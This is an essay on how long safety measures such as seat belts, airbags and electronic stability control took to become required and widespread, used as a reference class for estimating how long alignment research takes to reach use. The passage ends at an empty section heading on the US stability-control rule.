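# How long safety research takes to reach general use in cars, aviation and nuclear power

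## The stages between a safety finding and its general use

Safety engineering tries to keep machines from injuring people, even when some of their parts fail. Its findings have often reached the public slowly. In cars, airliners and nuclear reactors, known protective measures have commonly taken one to four decades to become legally required or to reach nearly every machine in service. This delay is called an *adoption lag*, and it is measured from a stated starting event, such as a finding, an invention or a first sale, to a stated end event, such as a legal requirement or near-universal use. The practical question is when safety research that succeeds today will begin to protect people.

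Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Anyone choosing between projects in this field needs at least a rough idea of how long safety research takes to reach general use. Some projects could produce results within months and others only after many years, and nobody knows how much time there is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he means roughly AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord argues that, for many purposes, a plan should have its effect before transformative AI arrives. His example is a book, which takes about five years to have real impact. He sees about a one in five chance that transformative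 AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have.

By the same arithmetic, a longer lag loses more of a safety measure's value. Suppose a measure takes twelve years to become a legal requirement and, in the worst case, protects nobody until then. If the process started in 2026, the measure would take effect in 2038, Ord's median date, and keep about half its value.

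Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that detailed plans built on techniques that are ready now are worth most if AI research becomes fully automated soon. Slow-maturing strategies are worth most if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Which projects count as slow depends on the lag between a safety finding and its general use, and there are few good estimates of that lag for AI. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant to Alignment*, supposed that it would take about 18 months to implement the best current idea, run basic tests and deploy it. This doesn't include the time after deployment for rival firms to follow or for a regulator to act.

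One argument is that the lag matters less than it seems because AI systems may soon do much of the research. According to *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025), an unfinished research programme can still pay off if AI systems take it up. Nikola Jurkovic replied in the comments that the AI agents would have to pursue that direction, which somebody would have to decide. Even if AI agents finished a programme in a week, a company would still have to put the finding to use.

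### Why compare AI with safety engineering

Estimating the lag for AI requires a *reference class*, a set of past cases that serves as a guide to a new one. Science in general is an imperfect reference class because a scientific result can count as a success once other scientists build on it, whereas a safety measure protects people only after a firm pays to put it into a product. Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the firm. Electronic stability control, for example, brakes individual wheels by computer when a car starts to skid. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles, put the system's cost at $479 per vehicle, including the antilock brakes it needs. The agency gave the "relatively high cost" as a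 reason why carmakers' voluntary efforts would fall short. An AI developer faces a similar choice when an alignment method uses computing power or delays a release.

Several works on AI policy draw on the same industries, mostly for methods and institutions rather than estimates of delay. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls safety and reliability engineering "particularly relevant" to managing AI risk and notes its long use in aircraft flight control and reactor control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who study aviation and nuclear regulators as possible models for AI oversight. The car industry's old slogan of "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement" drew attention away from the design of the vehicle, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a version of Ralph Nader's 1960s critique of carmakers now applies to AI companies.

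Not everyone accepts that AI safety is part of safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that this view excludes projects that would count under a broader definition based on preventing harm from AI. Comparing how long safety findings take to reach general use does not require settling this dispute. It requires only that firms must adopt the measure and bear its cost. Whether the comparison holds in other respects is harder to say, because an AI company can change a model for all its users overnight, while a carmaker cannot rebuild the cars it has sold.

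### Seven dated events

Medical researchers have had difficulty measuring adoption lags in their own field. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that put numbers on delays in health research. People often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice, and three of the studies did arrive at that figure, but they measured different things. One measured the time from original research to implementation, another traced advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of publications, and the third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. The first study added together durations from separate studies of different phases. One of those durations was a range of 6 to 13 years, so Morris and colleagues calculated that the total could be anything from 17 to 23 years.

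The value of research depends on how long it takes to reach use. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart disease earned a yearly return of 9 percent in better health, assuming a lag of 17 years. The return would have been 13 percent with a lag of 10 years and 6 percent with a lag of 25.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, proposed a remedy: choose events that have a clear date and measure the time between them. They began with nearly 200 candidate events and ended with 11, among them regulatory approval, first routine use and the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice. Safety engineering can manage with seven:

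1. **Finding.** Someone identifies a hazard and a way to reduce it.
2. **Working design.** Engineers have a version fit for a real product or a real workplace.
3. **Proof of effect.** Tests or accident data show that the measure reduces harm.
4. **Voluntary use.** The first firm sells or applies it without a legal duty to do so.
5. **Rule.** A regulator issues a final requirement.
6. **Full compliance.** The deadline arrives for everything and everyone the rule covers.
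7. **Near-universal use.** The measure is present in 95 percent of the equipment in service, old and new.

The total lag *L* is the sum of the six durations between neighbouring events:

*L* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄ + *d*₅ + *d*₆

Here *d*₁ is the time from finding to working design, and *d*₆ the time from full compliance to near-universal use.

The events do not always happen in this order. Stability control was on sale before anyone could prove its effect on the road, because the proof came from crashes of cars that had it. In that case *d*₃, the time from proof to voluntary use, is negative, and the sum is still correct. Some measures skip an event. Morris and colleagues mention lidocaine, which doctors widely gave to heart attack patients as a preventive for 25 years without any evidence that it worked. A measure that spreads without a rule has no fifth or sixth event, so the last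 interval runs from voluntary use to near-universal use.

When stages overlap, adding their lengths counts some of the time twice. Carmakers sold stability control at least partly voluntarily for 16 years, from 1995 until the US deadline of 2011, and from 2007 they were also coming into line with the rule. Adding the 16 years to those four gives 20 years for a period that lasted 16. Measuring from date to date avoids this error. Overlap also means that speeding up one activity may save little time if another is running alongside it, while running activities side by side can save a great deal. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how vaccines could go from research to use in 17 months when the usual figure is 17 years. The same paper calls some delay between discovery and routine use "inevitable and desirable", because testing for safety and effectiveness takes time.

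### One device, many lags

Electronic stability control has unusually clear dates. According to a timeline by Bosch, the German supplier that developed it, the company's researchers proposed their first ideas in 1983 and a development team started work in July 1984. In 1992 Bosch and Daimler-Benz started a joint project to reach production within 36 months. The system went on sale in the Mercedes-Benz S-class in September 1995. In April 2007 NHTSA issued a rule requiring it on nearly all new light vehicles by September 1, 2011. The best source for the years since then is *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body of the US insurance industry. It combines equipment records with vehicle registrations and projects them forward.

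| End event | Year | Years since first ideas (1983) | Years since first sale (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1995 | 12 | 0 |
| US rule | 2007 | 24 | 12 |
| Full compliance for new light vehicles | 2011 | 28 | 16 |
| Available on 80% of registered vehicles | 2023 | 40 | 28 |
| Available on 95% of registered vehicles (predicted) | 2034 | 51 | 39 |

The lag for this device is 12 or 51 years, depending on which stages are counted. Reaching 95 percent of cars takes 39 years from first sale: 12 before the rule, 4 for compliance and 23 for replacing old cars.

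The right starting date for a comparison depends on how far the work has progressed. A theorist with a promising idea about alignment is about where Bosch's researchers were in 1983, a dozen years of development away from having anything to sell. A team whose monitoring tool already runs in one company's product is closer to where Bosch was in 1995, when sales began. Using only the 12 years from sale to rule to estimate the theorist's wait would leave out the development years, which are half of the total.

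The choice of end date also depends on its purpose, because protection spreads gradually. The year of the rule is a poor guide to when drivers benefited from stability control. NHTSA found that carmakers had already fitted it to about 29 percent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by model year 2011 without a requirement. The year of full compliance is too early for many drivers, because the rule covers only new vehicles. Twelve years after that deadline, a fifth of registered vehicles were still models that had never offered the system. The year when half of registered vehicles have it may better describe the typical driver's wait. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that stability control took 16 years to reach a quarter of registered vehicles and that the institute expected it to take four more to reach half.

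These dates are less certain than they look. The same magazine article gave the institute's forecast for reaching 95 percent as 34 years, but by 2024 the forecast had risen to 39. Americans are also keeping their cars longer. The National Safety Council puts the average age of a passenger vehicle at 12.8 years, about a tenth more than a decade earlier. The institute's percentages also count every vehicle for which the system was available, including those whose buyers did not order it. They therefore overstate protection somewhat, though less each year as cars sold before the system became compulsory are scrapped.

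A legal requirement may also not apply to all vehicles at once. NHTSA gave companies that finish or alter partly built vehicles until September 2012 to comply, and its rule did not cover trucks above 10,000 pounds. In the Netherlands, according to the road safety institute SWOV, a requirement usually applies to newly approved models two years before it applies to all new cars. Confusing the two dates can make a comparison between countries wrong by two years.

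### What the US regulators can require

Much of the gap between full compliance and near-universal use depends on the regulator's power over equipment already in service, and NHTSA has little. The U.S. Code forbids making or selling a vehicle that fails a safety standard in force when it was built, but the ban on selling ends once the first buyer has bought the vehicle in good faith. A 2005 car without stability control therefore remains legal to resell. Recalls repair defects and do not add new equipment to old cars. After the deadline for new vehicles has passed, the agency mostly has to wait for owners to replace their vehicles.

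The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes US aviation rules, can require changes to aircraft already in service, even those that airlines have flown for twenty years. Its main tool is the airworthiness directive, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* page defines as a legally enforceable regulation to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. The FAA also sets the training that airlines must give their crews, so it can require practices as well as hardware. When it sets a deadline for a whole fleet, full compliance and near-universal use come at about the same time, whereas after a car rule near-universal use comes long after full compliance.

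The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and issues recommendations, but it has no power to make rules. A recipient can decline a recommendation, but the FAA explains in its database of the correspondence that the recipient must reply formally and say what it is or is not doing, and why. When a recommendation goes to the Secretary of Transportation, the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* section requires an answer within 90 days. The correspondence leaves a dated public record of when the regulator learned of a remedy and how it replied, which makes delays in aviation easier to measure than most.

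The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each power reactor individually and can change the terms of a licence after the plant has opened. Fewer than a hundred power reactors are in operation, compared with hundreds of millions of registered vehicles, so the NRC can track each plant until it complies with a requirement. The backfit rule limits the NRC's power over existing plants. The NRC must generally show that a change would substantially improve safety and that the gain justifies the cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant into line with existing requirements.

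## Seat belts and airbags: a mandate contested for two decades

NHTSA can require safety devices in new cars, but carmakers can challenge its rules in court, and Congress or a new president's appointees can undo them. The longest such dispute was over airbags. It began because most Americans were not wearing the seat belts their cars already had. In 1969 NHTSA announced that it was considering a mandate (a legal requirement) that would bring airbags into new cars, and Congress did not settle the matter until 1991.

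### Seat belts: fitted by 1968, widely worn by the 1990s

Volvo began installing three-point belts, which hold both the lap and the shoulder, in 1959. In 1967, the company presented a study of 28,000 Swedish crashes. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) reports that no belt wearer had died in a crash below 60 miles per hour, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12. Albaum, a former insurance executive, does not claim to be neutral, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a leading proponent of airbags, supported the book.

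NHTSA issued Standard 208 in the same year, requiring lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats of new cars and lap belts in the other seats. The standard took effect at the start of 1968, nine years after Volvo's first belts. The equivalent gap for stability control was 16 years.

But a belt protects only people who fasten it. In the late 1960s about a third of American motorists said they wore their lap belts, but observers who looked into cars found that only a fifth did. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010), 14 percent of drivers buckled up in 1983, 15 years after the rule that cars be fitted with belts. When a safety measure depends on its users, the date when nearly every car has it is a poor guide to when people are protected.

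Laws requiring people to wear belts did much to raise belt use. In 1970 Douglas Toms, then the head of NHTSA, said he had considered such a law but expected neither Congress nor any state legislature to pass one. New York passed the first in 1984. By 1994, 47 states had belt laws and 68 percent of people wore belts. Belt use had reached 84 percent by 2009. NHTSA also gives public education a large share of the credit.

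The 15 years of low belt use led to many avoidable deaths, because belts cut a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 percent. NHTSA (2015) estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 through 2012. Belts account for more than 330,000 of them, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

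### Making an airbag work

William Haddon, the first head of NHTSA, came from public health and wanted protection that required nothing of the driver, like the chlorine in drinking water. Such a device is called a *passive restraint*. The leading candidate was the airbag, a cushion that inflates between the occupant and the car's interior during a crash.

John Hetrick filed the first patent for a car airbag in August 1952. Over the next three years, others patented a trigger and a bag stored in the instrument panel. Ford took up the idea in 1957 but got little further than identifying two requirements: a sensor to detect the crash and a gas supply that could fill the bag in about 40 milliseconds, before the occupant hit the interior.

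Serious development of airbags began around 1964. Ford and a supplier, Eaton, Yale and Towne, started a joint project in 1966, and in 1968 their engineers described a working concept in which high-pressure gas would fill a bag folded behind the instrument panel. The results of 42 sled tests, which imitate the sudden stop of a crash, were promising, but the sensor still had to respond within 20 milliseconds. Around this time the engineer Allen Breed invented a reliable crash sensor that cost five dollars, according to ConsumerAffairs' *A Short History of the Airbag*. Eaton hoped to have a system ready in three or four years, but a Ford spokesman thought ten years more likely.

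### A deadline that kept moving

In July 1969 NHTSA gave notice that it might require passive restraints by January 1972. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject. The main decisions changed the deadline for front seats as follows.

| Date | Decision | Deadline for new cars |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | First notice | January 1972 |
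| May 1970 | Formal proposal | January 1973 |
| November 1970 | First rule | July 1973 |
| March 1971 | Revised rule | August 1973 |
| February 1972 | Delay, with belts and an interlock allowed meanwhile | August 1975 |
| 1975 | Further delay | August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Suspension | None |
| 1977 | New mandate | Model years 1982 to 1984 |
| April 1981 | Delay for large cars | September 1982 |
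| October 1981 | Withdrawal | None |
| July 1984 | Compromise rule | Model years 1987 to 1990 |
| 1991 | Statute requiring airbags | September 1997 for cars, September 1998 for light trucks |

The early postponements were short and came in response to carmakers' requests for more time. The one adopted in February 1972 was more political. Toms told a newspaper that President Nixon was very concerned about the carmakers' finances, and Transportation Secretary John Volpe described negotiations with Ford and Chrysler in a memo to the White House that was not in the public record. The resulting rule let carmakers fit an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the front-seat occupants have fastened their belts. NHTSA had rejected interlocks as inconvenient and possibly unsafe in September 1970, and Albaum notes that there was no research on their effectiveness.

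Chrysler, Ford and American Motors had meanwhile challenged the passive-restraint requirement in court. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the requirement but blocked its enforcement, because NHTSA had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough to ensure that two laboratories testing the same car would reach the same result. NHTSA had admitted in 1971 that the specification was incomplete. The agency therefore lost time because its test was not ready, regardless of whether airbags were.

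Most carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Congress responded in 1974 by forbidding NHTSA to require interlocks or continuous warning buzzers. It also gave itself the power to veto any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than belts.

General Motors was the only company to put airbags on the road in significant numbers. It built a test fleet of about 1,000 Chevrolets for the 1973 model year, then sold about 10,000 cars with optional airbags in model years 1974 to 1976. It ended the programme, citing a lack of consumer interest.

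In December 1976, Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them. He proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, cancelled the demonstration within months and issued a new mandate, which was to start with large cars in model year 1982 and cover all cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The mandate survived a court challenge and a review by Congress. After the change of administration in 1981, the new secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule in February, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, and NHTSA withdrew it in October.

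### The State Farm decision and the 1984 compromise

NHTSA had a plausible reason for withdrawing the 1977 rule. Carmakers could comply with either airbags or automatic seat belts, which attach to the door and close around the occupant. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned automatic belts for about 99 percent, and most of these belts were easy to detach permanently. The agency concluded that it could no longer count on any significant benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion.

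State Farm, a car insurer, sued. The carmakers' association argued that courts should review the withdrawal of a rule as lightly as they review an agency's refusal to write one. In June 1983 the Supreme Court disagreed and applied the same test to withdrawing a rule as to issuing one. It held that an agency that reverses itself must explain why.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed this test on airbags. If detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to require airbags instead, and the agency had not discussed that option. The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. White, writing for the majority, pointed out that an automatic belt keeps working unless someone disconnects it, so people's inertia favours its use. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought that NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts. The decision sent the question back to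 the agency but did not restore the 1977 deadlines.

Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued the compromise rule in July 1984, after what the U.S. Department of Justice later called nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. It required automatic protection in 10 percent of cars for model year 1987, 25 percent for 1988, 40 percent for 1989 and all cars from September 1989. Carmakers could still choose between airbags and automatic belts. Dole also promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws by April 1989, which gave carmakers a reason to campaign for such laws. Many states passed them, but the federal requirement stayed in force.

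Airbags then spread faster than the law required. Mercedes-Benz fitted them voluntarily in model year 1985, and Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its 1990 cars. NHTSA encouraged this by letting carmakers postpone automatic protection for the front passenger if they gave the driver an airbag. The 1991 statute ended the choice between devices by requiring airbags for both the driver and the front passenger, together with ordinary lap and shoulder belts.

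### Testing the manufacturers' case

Carmakers objected that airbags cost too much, were not ready and would annoy the public. Ford added that seat belts, when worn, protected people at least as well.

Ford was right on the last point. *Airbags*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety page by Becky Mueller, cites NHTSA estimates that belts alone cut the risk of death in frontal crashes by 50 percent, airbags alone by 34 percent and the two together by 61 percent. Airbags may do even less for people without belts. SWOV's *What is the safety effect of airbags?* cites an assessment of 22 crash studies that found 15 percent fewer fatal crashes when belted drivers also had airbags, but no significant effect for unbelted drivers. NHTSA's first rule in November 1970 had dropped the seat belt requirement because so few people wore belts. If it had taken effect, carmakers could have sold cars with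 airbags and no belts.

The objection about cost holds up less well. In 1971 Ford put the price at $100 for the front seats and about as much for the rear, while NHTSA expected half that. When the Supreme Court heard the State Farm case, nobody disputed that the restraints would easily justify their cost if people used them. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that all US car safety standards together cost about $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019 and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. Most of those benefits are a money value placed on life and health. Economic savings alone, such as avoided medical care and lost work, came to $3.7 trillion. The analysis is NHTSA's assessment of its own rules, and it does not show that the benefits of each rule exceeded its cost.

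After the interlock, it was reasonable to fear public resistance. But an interlock gets in the driver's way on every trip, while an airbag goes unnoticed until a crash. According to Albaum, driver airbags had strong sales appeal by the early 1990s, and buyers preferred them to automatic belts. This doesn't prove that Coleman misjudged the public in 1976, because attitudes to safety had changed since then.

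The claim that airbags were not ready was largely correct in 1970. Ford's tests had shown bags opening too late in angled crashes, and General Motors had not yet shown that its sensors were reliable. Yet General Motors offered that year to fit airbags in 150,000 cars in model year 1973 and in all its cars by 1975. By 1981 the regulator, NHTSA, no longer considered immaturity a serious objection, and it called the basic technology sound in the same rulemaking that withdrew the mandate.

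Regulators also promised too much. Mueller cites estimates that frontal airbags saved 4,330 lives in 2019 and 70,059 in total through that year. The 2019 figure is about a third of the yearly figure NHTSA gave in 1977, though the comparison is rough because the earlier estimate also counted automatic belts and assumed that people rarely buckled up. Belts have continued to save more lives than airbags. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2014 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2015) gives 12,802 lives saved by belts in 2014 and 2,396 by frontal airbags.

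### Deaths caused by airbags

In 1991 NHTSA investigators confirmed the first death caused by a frontal airbag, and in 1993 the first death of a child. The agency estimates that airbags killed more than 290 people in minor and moderate crashes between 1990 and 2008. About 68 percent were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those passengers, roughly 180, were infants and children. Most of the children were unbelted or in rear-facing seats that put their heads close to the bag. Short drivers who sat near the steering wheel were also at risk.

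NHTSA estimates that airbags saved about 27,000 people over nearly the same period, or more than 90 for each person they killed. More than four-fifths of those saved were drivers, but most of those killed were children.

Engineers had known of the danger for more than two decades. In August 1969 General Motors reported a test in which an inflating airbag threw back a dummy representing a six-year-old with lethal force. Ford found the same year that an airbag could kill a child standing close to it. When Ford raised the problem of badly positioned occupants in a 1971 advertisement, NHTSA replied that solutions existed.

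The rule's crash test helped prolong the danger, because a bag that must stop an unbelted adult in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier has to inflate very forcefully. In March 1997 NHTSA allowed carmakers to use a sled test instead, which let them fit weaker bags from the 1998 models onward. The pressure in the new bags rose 24 to 30 percent more slowly. A rule of May 2000 then required advanced airbags, which adjust to a small occupant or a child seat. Carmakers introduced them from model year 2003, and all new light vehicles had to have them by September 2007. According to William Hollowell, a former NHTSA research director, a further change in 2006 raised the speed of the crash test with a belted dummy of a small woman from 30 to 35 miles per hour.

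After a national campaign began in 1996, many parents moved their children to the back seat before new airbag designs had become widespread. The share of children up to age three riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001, and airbag deaths in that group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged 8 to 12, neither the share riding in front nor the number of airbag deaths changed much, which suggests that the early drop in deaths came mainly from moving children to the back seat. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child killed by an airbag in a vehicle of model year 2004 or later.

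Some inflators made later by the Japanese supplier Takata had a different fault. They could burst and throw metal fragments into the car. The resulting recall is the largest in US history and covers tens of millions of vehicles. Mueller gives 23 confirmed deaths in the United States and more than 250 reported injuries, with 6 million vehicles still unrepaired. Longer debate in the 1970s could not have exposed this defect, because Takata had not yet made the inflators.

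### What the delay bought and what it cost

The delay did prevent some mistakes. Cars built to the first deadlines would have had unproven sensors, and some might have had no seat belts. NHTSA would have tested the cars with a crash dummy it had not fully specified. Airbags could also have posed a greater danger to children, because far fewer people wore belts in the 1970s.

Despite the delay, airbags were still dangerous to children when they reached the mass market, and they were redesigned only after deaths on the road. Measuring such a rare danger requires a great many cars. In 1996 and 1997, airbags killed about 80 children per 100 million vehicle-years, by NHTSA's figures. At that rate, the 10,000 cars that General Motors sold in the 1970s would have been expected to cause 0.08 child deaths in ten years, too few to reveal the problem. The 500,000 cars in Coleman's proposed trial would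 have been expected to cause about four. The airbags of the 1970s were different, so these figures indicate only the scale, but they suggest that a large trial could have exposed the problem more than a decade earlier and with fewer deaths. Between Coleman's decision and Dole's, the United States had neither the trial nor a mandate in force.

Published estimates of the lives lost to the delay are hard to find. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), write that deferring to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives" but give no number in their summary of the airbag case. A rough estimate of the total loss is the length of the delay in years multiplied by the number of lives saved each year once every car has the device, because the delay pushes back the device's entire spread through the cars on the road.

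The 1977 mandate would have covered all new cars by model year 1984, but the compromise didn't cover them all until 1990. In 1980 NHTSA expected the mandate to save 9,000 more lives per year. At that rate, the six-year delay would have meant 54,000 more deaths. The estimate falls to about 26,000 if it is based on the 4,330 lives that airbags saved in 2019.

Both results are probably too high. They are based on the assumption that the 1977 rule would have protected people as well as NHTSA hoped, but carmakers were planning detachable belts for nearly every car. If most owners had disconnected them, withdrawing the rule would have led to few additional deaths. The compromise also gave carmakers their reason to support belt laws, and belts save several times as many lives as airbags. Those laws might have come later if the 1977 mandate had survived. It is plausible that thousands of lives were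 lost, but the evidence does not support a precise figure.

The dispute also changed how NHTSA worked. According to Mashaw and Harfst, defeats in court and political resistance led the agency to largely abandon rulemaking by the mid-1980s and concentrate on recalls. When it returned to writing rules around 2000, it mostly required devices that carmakers were already fitting or planning to fit, such as stability control. Carmakers had little reason to oppose these rules, but many of the devices might have become nearly universal without a mandate.

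## Electronic stability control: from first sale to legal requirement

NHTSA published its final rule on stability control in April 2007, less than seven months after proposing it. For airbags, 22 years had passed between the first notice and the statute that required them. The agency thought stability control might bring the largest safety benefit of any device since the seat belt, and the rule met much less resistance than airbags had. By then carmakers had been selling the system for twelve years, and researchers had found its effect in the crash records of several countries.

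### How the system corrects a skid

A skidding car no longer goes where the driver steers it. It rotates too far and may spin if the rear tires lose their grip, or rotates too little and runs wide of the bend if the front tires do.

Stability control detects a skid by comparing the driver's steering with the car's motion. A computer uses the steering wheel angle and the car's speed to calculate how fast the car should be turning. Other sensors measure the car's sideways acceleration and its *yaw rate*, which is how fast it is rotating about its vertical axis. When the car's measured motion doesn't match what the driver is steering for, the system brakes a single wheel. Dang (2007), in *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems*, gives the example of a car whose tail slides to the right, so that it rotates counterclockwise. Braking the right front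 wheel turns the car back clockwise. The computer can also cut engine power. The system does this in a fraction of a second, and the driver often doesn't notice.

Much of the hardware for stability control already existed in antilock brakes, which have speed sensors and can work each wheel's brake separately. *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* (2004), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes stability control as an extension of antilock brakes.

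### From luxury cars to the moose test

Bosch and Mercedes-Benz brought electronic antilock brakes to market in 1978. They later worked together on stability control, which took 12 years to get from Bosch's first ideas to the first sale, in the luxury S-class. The joint project took up only the last three of those years.

Stability control came to small cars after an embarrassing test failure for Mercedes. In October 1997, testers from the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* rolled the new A-Class in a manoeuvre that imitates swerving around a moose. Mercedes suspended deliveries, altered the suspension and made stability control standard on the model. Safety Research & Strategies (2004) reports that it also retrofitted the system to the 1997 cars. Stability control had become standard on the cheapest Mercedes within about two years of its debut in a luxury saloon, which made it hard for other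 European carmakers to keep treating it as a luxury.

Kreiss reported that by 2005 more than 60 percent of recently registered vehicles in Germany had electronic stability control. The moose test probably contributed, though nobody seems to have separated its influence from the usual spread of new features to cheaper cars.

The United States was well behind. Mercedes and BMW introduced stability control there in 1997, and in 2004 it was standard on 23 percent of model lines and optional on another 14 percent, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. Only 16 percent of the 2004 vehicles sold had the system, by Dang's figures, because many of the models sold in small numbers and not every buyer ordered the option. Among all registered vehicles that year, it was standard on 2 percent and optional on 5 percent. Imports accounted for much of the early spread. About 46 percent of imported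 cars of model year 2004 had it, compared with 8 percent of cars built in the United States.

### Finding the effect in ordinary crash records

Nobody ran a controlled trial of stability control, so researchers had to use police records, which did not show whether a car had the system. A simple count of crashes could also be misleading, because nobody knew how many miles cars with and without the system had travelled, or on what roads.

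Dang, a statistician at NHTSA, worked around the missing equipment records by choosing models that had gone from not offering stability control to having it as standard, and leaving out those on which it was optional. She could then use the model and year in a crashed car's vehicle identification number to tell whether it had the system. The Lexus LS400, for example, lacked stability control in 1997 and 1998 and had it in 1999 and 2000. On a reviewer's advice, she also dropped the 2003 and 2004 Toyota 4Runner, because a redesign had made it harder to roll over and including it would have made stability control look more effective than it was.

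Because the cars' mileage was unknown, she estimated their exposure to traffic from crashes that the system could hardly have prevented. These *control crashes* included ones in which the car was parked, was moving at less than 10 miles per hour, was struck from behind, or was in a collision on a dry road that was not its driver's fault. Less driving would reduce crashes of every kind, while an effective system would reduce skidding crashes relative to control crashes.

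Dang's counts for fatal crashes of passenger cars from 1997 to 2004 show how the calculation works:

| Type of fatal crash | Cars without the system | Cars with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | 166 | 183 |
| Single-vehicle crashes off the road | 217 | 154 |

The cars without stability control had 217 / 166 = 1.31 crashes off the road for each control crash. At that rate, the cars with the system should have had about 183 × 1.31 = 239 such crashes. They had 154, which is 36 percent fewer. In general, the estimated reduction is

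*E* = 1 − (*d* / *b*) / (*c* / *a*)

where *a* and *b* are control crashes without and with the system, and *c* and *d* are the crashes it might prevent, in the same order.

The 90 percent confidence interval for this result is wide, from 18 to 50 percent, because there were so few crashes. The method does not require every crash off the road to have begun with a skid. A careless driver can steer off the road in a car that is under full control, and including such crashes only makes the reduction for the whole category smaller. A more serious problem would arise if stability control also prevented some of the control crashes, because the estimate would then be too low.

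### The studies of 2003 to 2006

Aga and Okada published the first study in 2003, comparing three Toyota models in Japan with and without the system. Dang reports that they found 36 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes per vehicle and 28 percent fewer head-on collisions.

In *The effectiveness of ESP (Electronic Stability Program) in reducing real life accidents*, Lie, Tingvall and colleagues (2004) studied Swedish injury crashes from 2000 to 2002, using rear-end collisions on dry roads as the control. They estimated that the system reduced other crashes by 22 percent, with a margin of error of 21 percentage points, which only just excluded zero. The estimates were higher on wet roads (32 percent) and on ice and snow (38 percent), as one would expect of a device that corrects skids, but the margins were too wide to establish that the effect differed by road condition. In 2006, after looking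 at more crashes, the team estimated that the system prevented about half of serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes on slippery roads.

NHTSA's first results, from September 2004, covered crashes in five states from 1997 to 2002 and fatal crashes nationwide through 2003. The sample was far from typical because Mercedes and BMW made up 61 percent of the cars, and Toyota and Lexus made up 78 percent of the SUVs.

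The same year, Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared models that were identical except for stability control. He divided their crashes by the number of registered vehicles, so his result did not depend on the choice of control crashes. Using two years of police reports from seven states, he found 41 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes among vehicles with the system. Over three years, he found 56 percent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes. In 2006 the institute extended the comparison to ten states, which gave it enough data to separate cars from SUVs. The University of Michigan also published estimates that year.

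| Study | Single-vehicle crashes counted | Reduction, cars | Reduction, SUVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2004 | All reported, five states | 35% | 67% |
| NHTSA, 2004 | Fatal | 30% | 63% |
| Insurance Institute, 2006 | All reported, ten states | 33% | 49% |
| Insurance Institute, 2006 | Fatal | 53% | 59% |
| University of Michigan, 2006 | Fatal | 31% | 50% |

The estimated reductions in fatal car crashes range from 30 to 53 percent, but all the studies found a large benefit, and a greater one for SUVs, which are taller and roll over more easily. Because the studies did not all use the same method, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single estimate. The Michigan researchers also checked whether the cars with stability control did better merely because they were newer. The reductions remained when they compared only vehicles no more than three years old.

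The benefit across all crashes was much smaller. Dang found that stability control reduced police-reported crashes of every kind by 8 percent for cars and 10 percent for light trucks and vans, a category that includes SUVs. The system is valuable because it prevents the types of crash that most often kill people. It reduced fatal rollovers by 70 percent for cars and 88 percent for light trucks and vans.

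### The statute and the US rule

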